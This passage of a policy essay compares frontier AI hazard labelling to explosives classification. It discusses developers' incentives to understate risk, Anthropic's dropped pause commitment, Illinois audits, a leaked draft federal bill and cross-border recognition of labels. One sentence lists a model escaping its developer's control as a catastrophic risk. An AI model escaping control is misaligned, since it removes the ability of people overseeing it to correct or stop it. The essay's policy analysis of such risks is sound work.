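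Some thresholds depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets the company justify releasing a model partly by how little risk the model adds to what competitors already offer. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a threat. Stelling and colleagues point out that under such rules, one company's lower standards can lower the baseline for all the others.

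### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, mainly because of competition. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

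Anthropic (2026) also wrote that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic added that federal action had been slow, and that no company could meet the highest security standard without help from the national security community.

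A further reason, according to GovAI, is that declaring a model over the threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Anthropic had identified this conflict of interest in its own policy, and an independent classifier is meant to remove it.

Critics cared more about the promise than about the reasons for changing it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any laboratory's safety commitments worthless. GovAI's researchers were more sympathetic, noting that an escape clause had always made the commitment conditional. They prefer honesty about its limits to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely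 to release a model with unacceptable risks, and worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

The argument about competition is reasonable, but it supports a rule that binds every developer. A fireworks company that finds the 64-metre storage distance too expensive can't abolish it, and neither can its competitors. GovAI similarly argued in its review that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should press harder for regulation.

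### Outside checks on developers

Outsiders now check developers' claims, but none of them assigns a model's rating. OpenAI itself rated the Astra models Critical, and Britain's AISI found that its own results supported that rating. The US government has a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before wide release. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, the White House shared an outline of the process with a handful of companies but had not published the details, and more than two dozen advocates on the left and right asked it to publish them. A hospital or a foreign government could make little use of a label based on an unpublished process.

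Invited reviewers can go into more depth, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report, but the developer chooses them. Under the February policy, Anthropic has to obtain an outside review only if it has significantly redacted its report and the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar. GovAI describes the rest of the arrangement as Anthropic grading its own homework.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year to hire an independent auditor annually from 1 January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

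Law firms describe the audit differently. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it a safety audit of frontier models, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it an annual compliance audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes an audit of the developer's compliance. If it is a compliance audit, an auditor could find that a developer had followed all its procedures even though it had set its thresholds too high. An explosives authority, by contrast, has a say in which division an explosive is assigned to.

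### The draft federal bill

Congress could replace the Illinois audits before they begin. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would require independent evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and check the laboratories' models. A laboratory could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

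The evaluators would not need a licence. Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that they could also certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This is plausible, because a laboratory unhappy with a strict evaluator could hire another the next year.

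To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophic harm, using the thresholds in California's SB 53 of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Hashim, the court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

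In the explosives system, a producer must satisfy the authority before shipping a product. The draft reverses this burden of proof by letting a developer release a model unless the government wins in court. It would be sensible to let developers appeal against a label in court, but assigning labels there would be slow.

Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the part of its draft bill that overrides state laws, including the Illinois law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, who described the draft as a translation of Anthropic's published proposals into legislative language and said it did not include everything the company would like to see in law. Hashim, who is very critical of the draft, still considers it better than the main rival bill on security and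 automated AI research.

### Whether a public authority should decide

The best argument for a public authority is that the classifier should not gain from a low label. A developer that is thinking only about money will understate a model's hazard if:

savings from the lower label > chance of being caught × penalty

A fine as small as the Illinois maximum for a first violation, $1 million, would be a weak deterrent to false labels by itself. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the point at which the Illinois audits begin to apply, earns about $9.6 million a week. If a severe label delayed a model that brings in a tenth of this revenue by six weeks, the delay would cost about $5.8 million. The developer would therefore save money by using a false label and paying the $1 million fine, even if it were certain to be caught. Real developers have more to lose than the fine, because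 a false label could also lead to lawsuits and lost customers.

Public authorities have conflicts of interest too. A government may want its own AI companies to beat foreign ones, or may have a quarrel with a particular company. Hashim thinks the draft bill reflects such a quarrel and calls the bill the work of a company that "has been targeted by a capricious executive branch". An authority can also know about false labels and do little, as the Dutch government did before Enschede.

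Developers have advantages as classifiers because they know how they trained the model, can test it months before outsiders get access, and employ many of the people best at eliciting its abilities. An authority without comparable staff might approve whatever the developer sent it, or take so long that a newer model had replaced the one it was examining. Anthropic's laboratory trial in biology had the same delay problem even without a regulator.

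These advantages are reasons for developers to supply the evidence, but they don't justify letting developers make the decision. Explosives producers also know their products better than the authority does. A joint arrangement for AI could work like this:

1. The developer tests the model, hands over all the results, including the failures, and proposes a division.
2. The authority assigns a licensed laboratory to repeat the most important tests, with the safeguards off.
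3. The developer pays a fixed fee to the authority, which pays the laboratory.
4. The authority decides, and the developer can appeal to a court.

The fee would pass through the authority so that a developer could not shop for a lenient laboratory. Until the authority decided, the developer could offer the model to vetted users under a provisional label, so that a slow authority would not block every release. The authority would need enough expert staff to question a laboratory's results, and would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

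A proposal before Congress already includes part of this arrangement. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June House draft under which a federal centre for AI standards would license and oversee independent verification organisations. The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democratic representative introduced in July. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state AI laws.

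### Would rival states accept each other's labels?

The United States, China and Russia all help write the Model Regulations and base at least some of their domestic rules on them, despite being rivals in much else. Conditions that made this cooperation possible for dangerous goods are only partly present for AI.

Exporters and importing countries share an interest in the fireworks trade. An exporter wants its fireworks to cross borders under a single label, and the importing country wants the fireworks. AI developers also want foreign customers, but a government may prefer to keep a rival's models out, and an unfavourable label would be a convenient way to do so. It might also give its own companies' models lenient labels to help them sell abroad.

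Labels are also harder to verify for AI models than for explosives. A state that doubts the label on a box of fireworks can buy a few boxes and burn them. To check the label on an American model's weights, Chinese testers would need to run the model without its safeguards, and the US government would be unlikely to allow that. American testers can already download China's open-weight models and examine them. Foreign states can therefore check labels most easily on open-weight models, whose use is also the hardest to restrict after release.

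Explosives also change slowly enough for a two-year revision cycle. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about a hundredfold in two years, so a test that was difficult when a committee approved it could be trivial by the time it became law. The committee could revise the definitions of the divisions every two years, because a threshold such as 50 deaths would keep its meaning, and let a smaller technical body replace the tests every few months.

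States would first have to agree on what counts as good evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. Without shared standards, a developer could apply in whichever country had the easiest tests and use the label everywhere.

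Rival states might still recognise each other's classifications in a limited way. Each could provisionally accept another's severe labels but insist on its own tests before accepting a mild one. Wrongly accepting a severe label would mainly delay a product, whereas wrongly accepting a mild one could leave a dangerous model with too few precautions. The rule could discourage states from using severe labels against foreign competitors by requiring them to publish enough of their evidence for others to judge it, and by letting the provisional label lapse if nobody could reproduce the result.

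Allies willing to give each other's testers access to their models could be the first to fully recognise each other's classifications. The explosives system has never required every state to trust every other, and some authorities still insist on making their own classifications. Rival states could at least agree on definitions and test methods without either side handing over a model.
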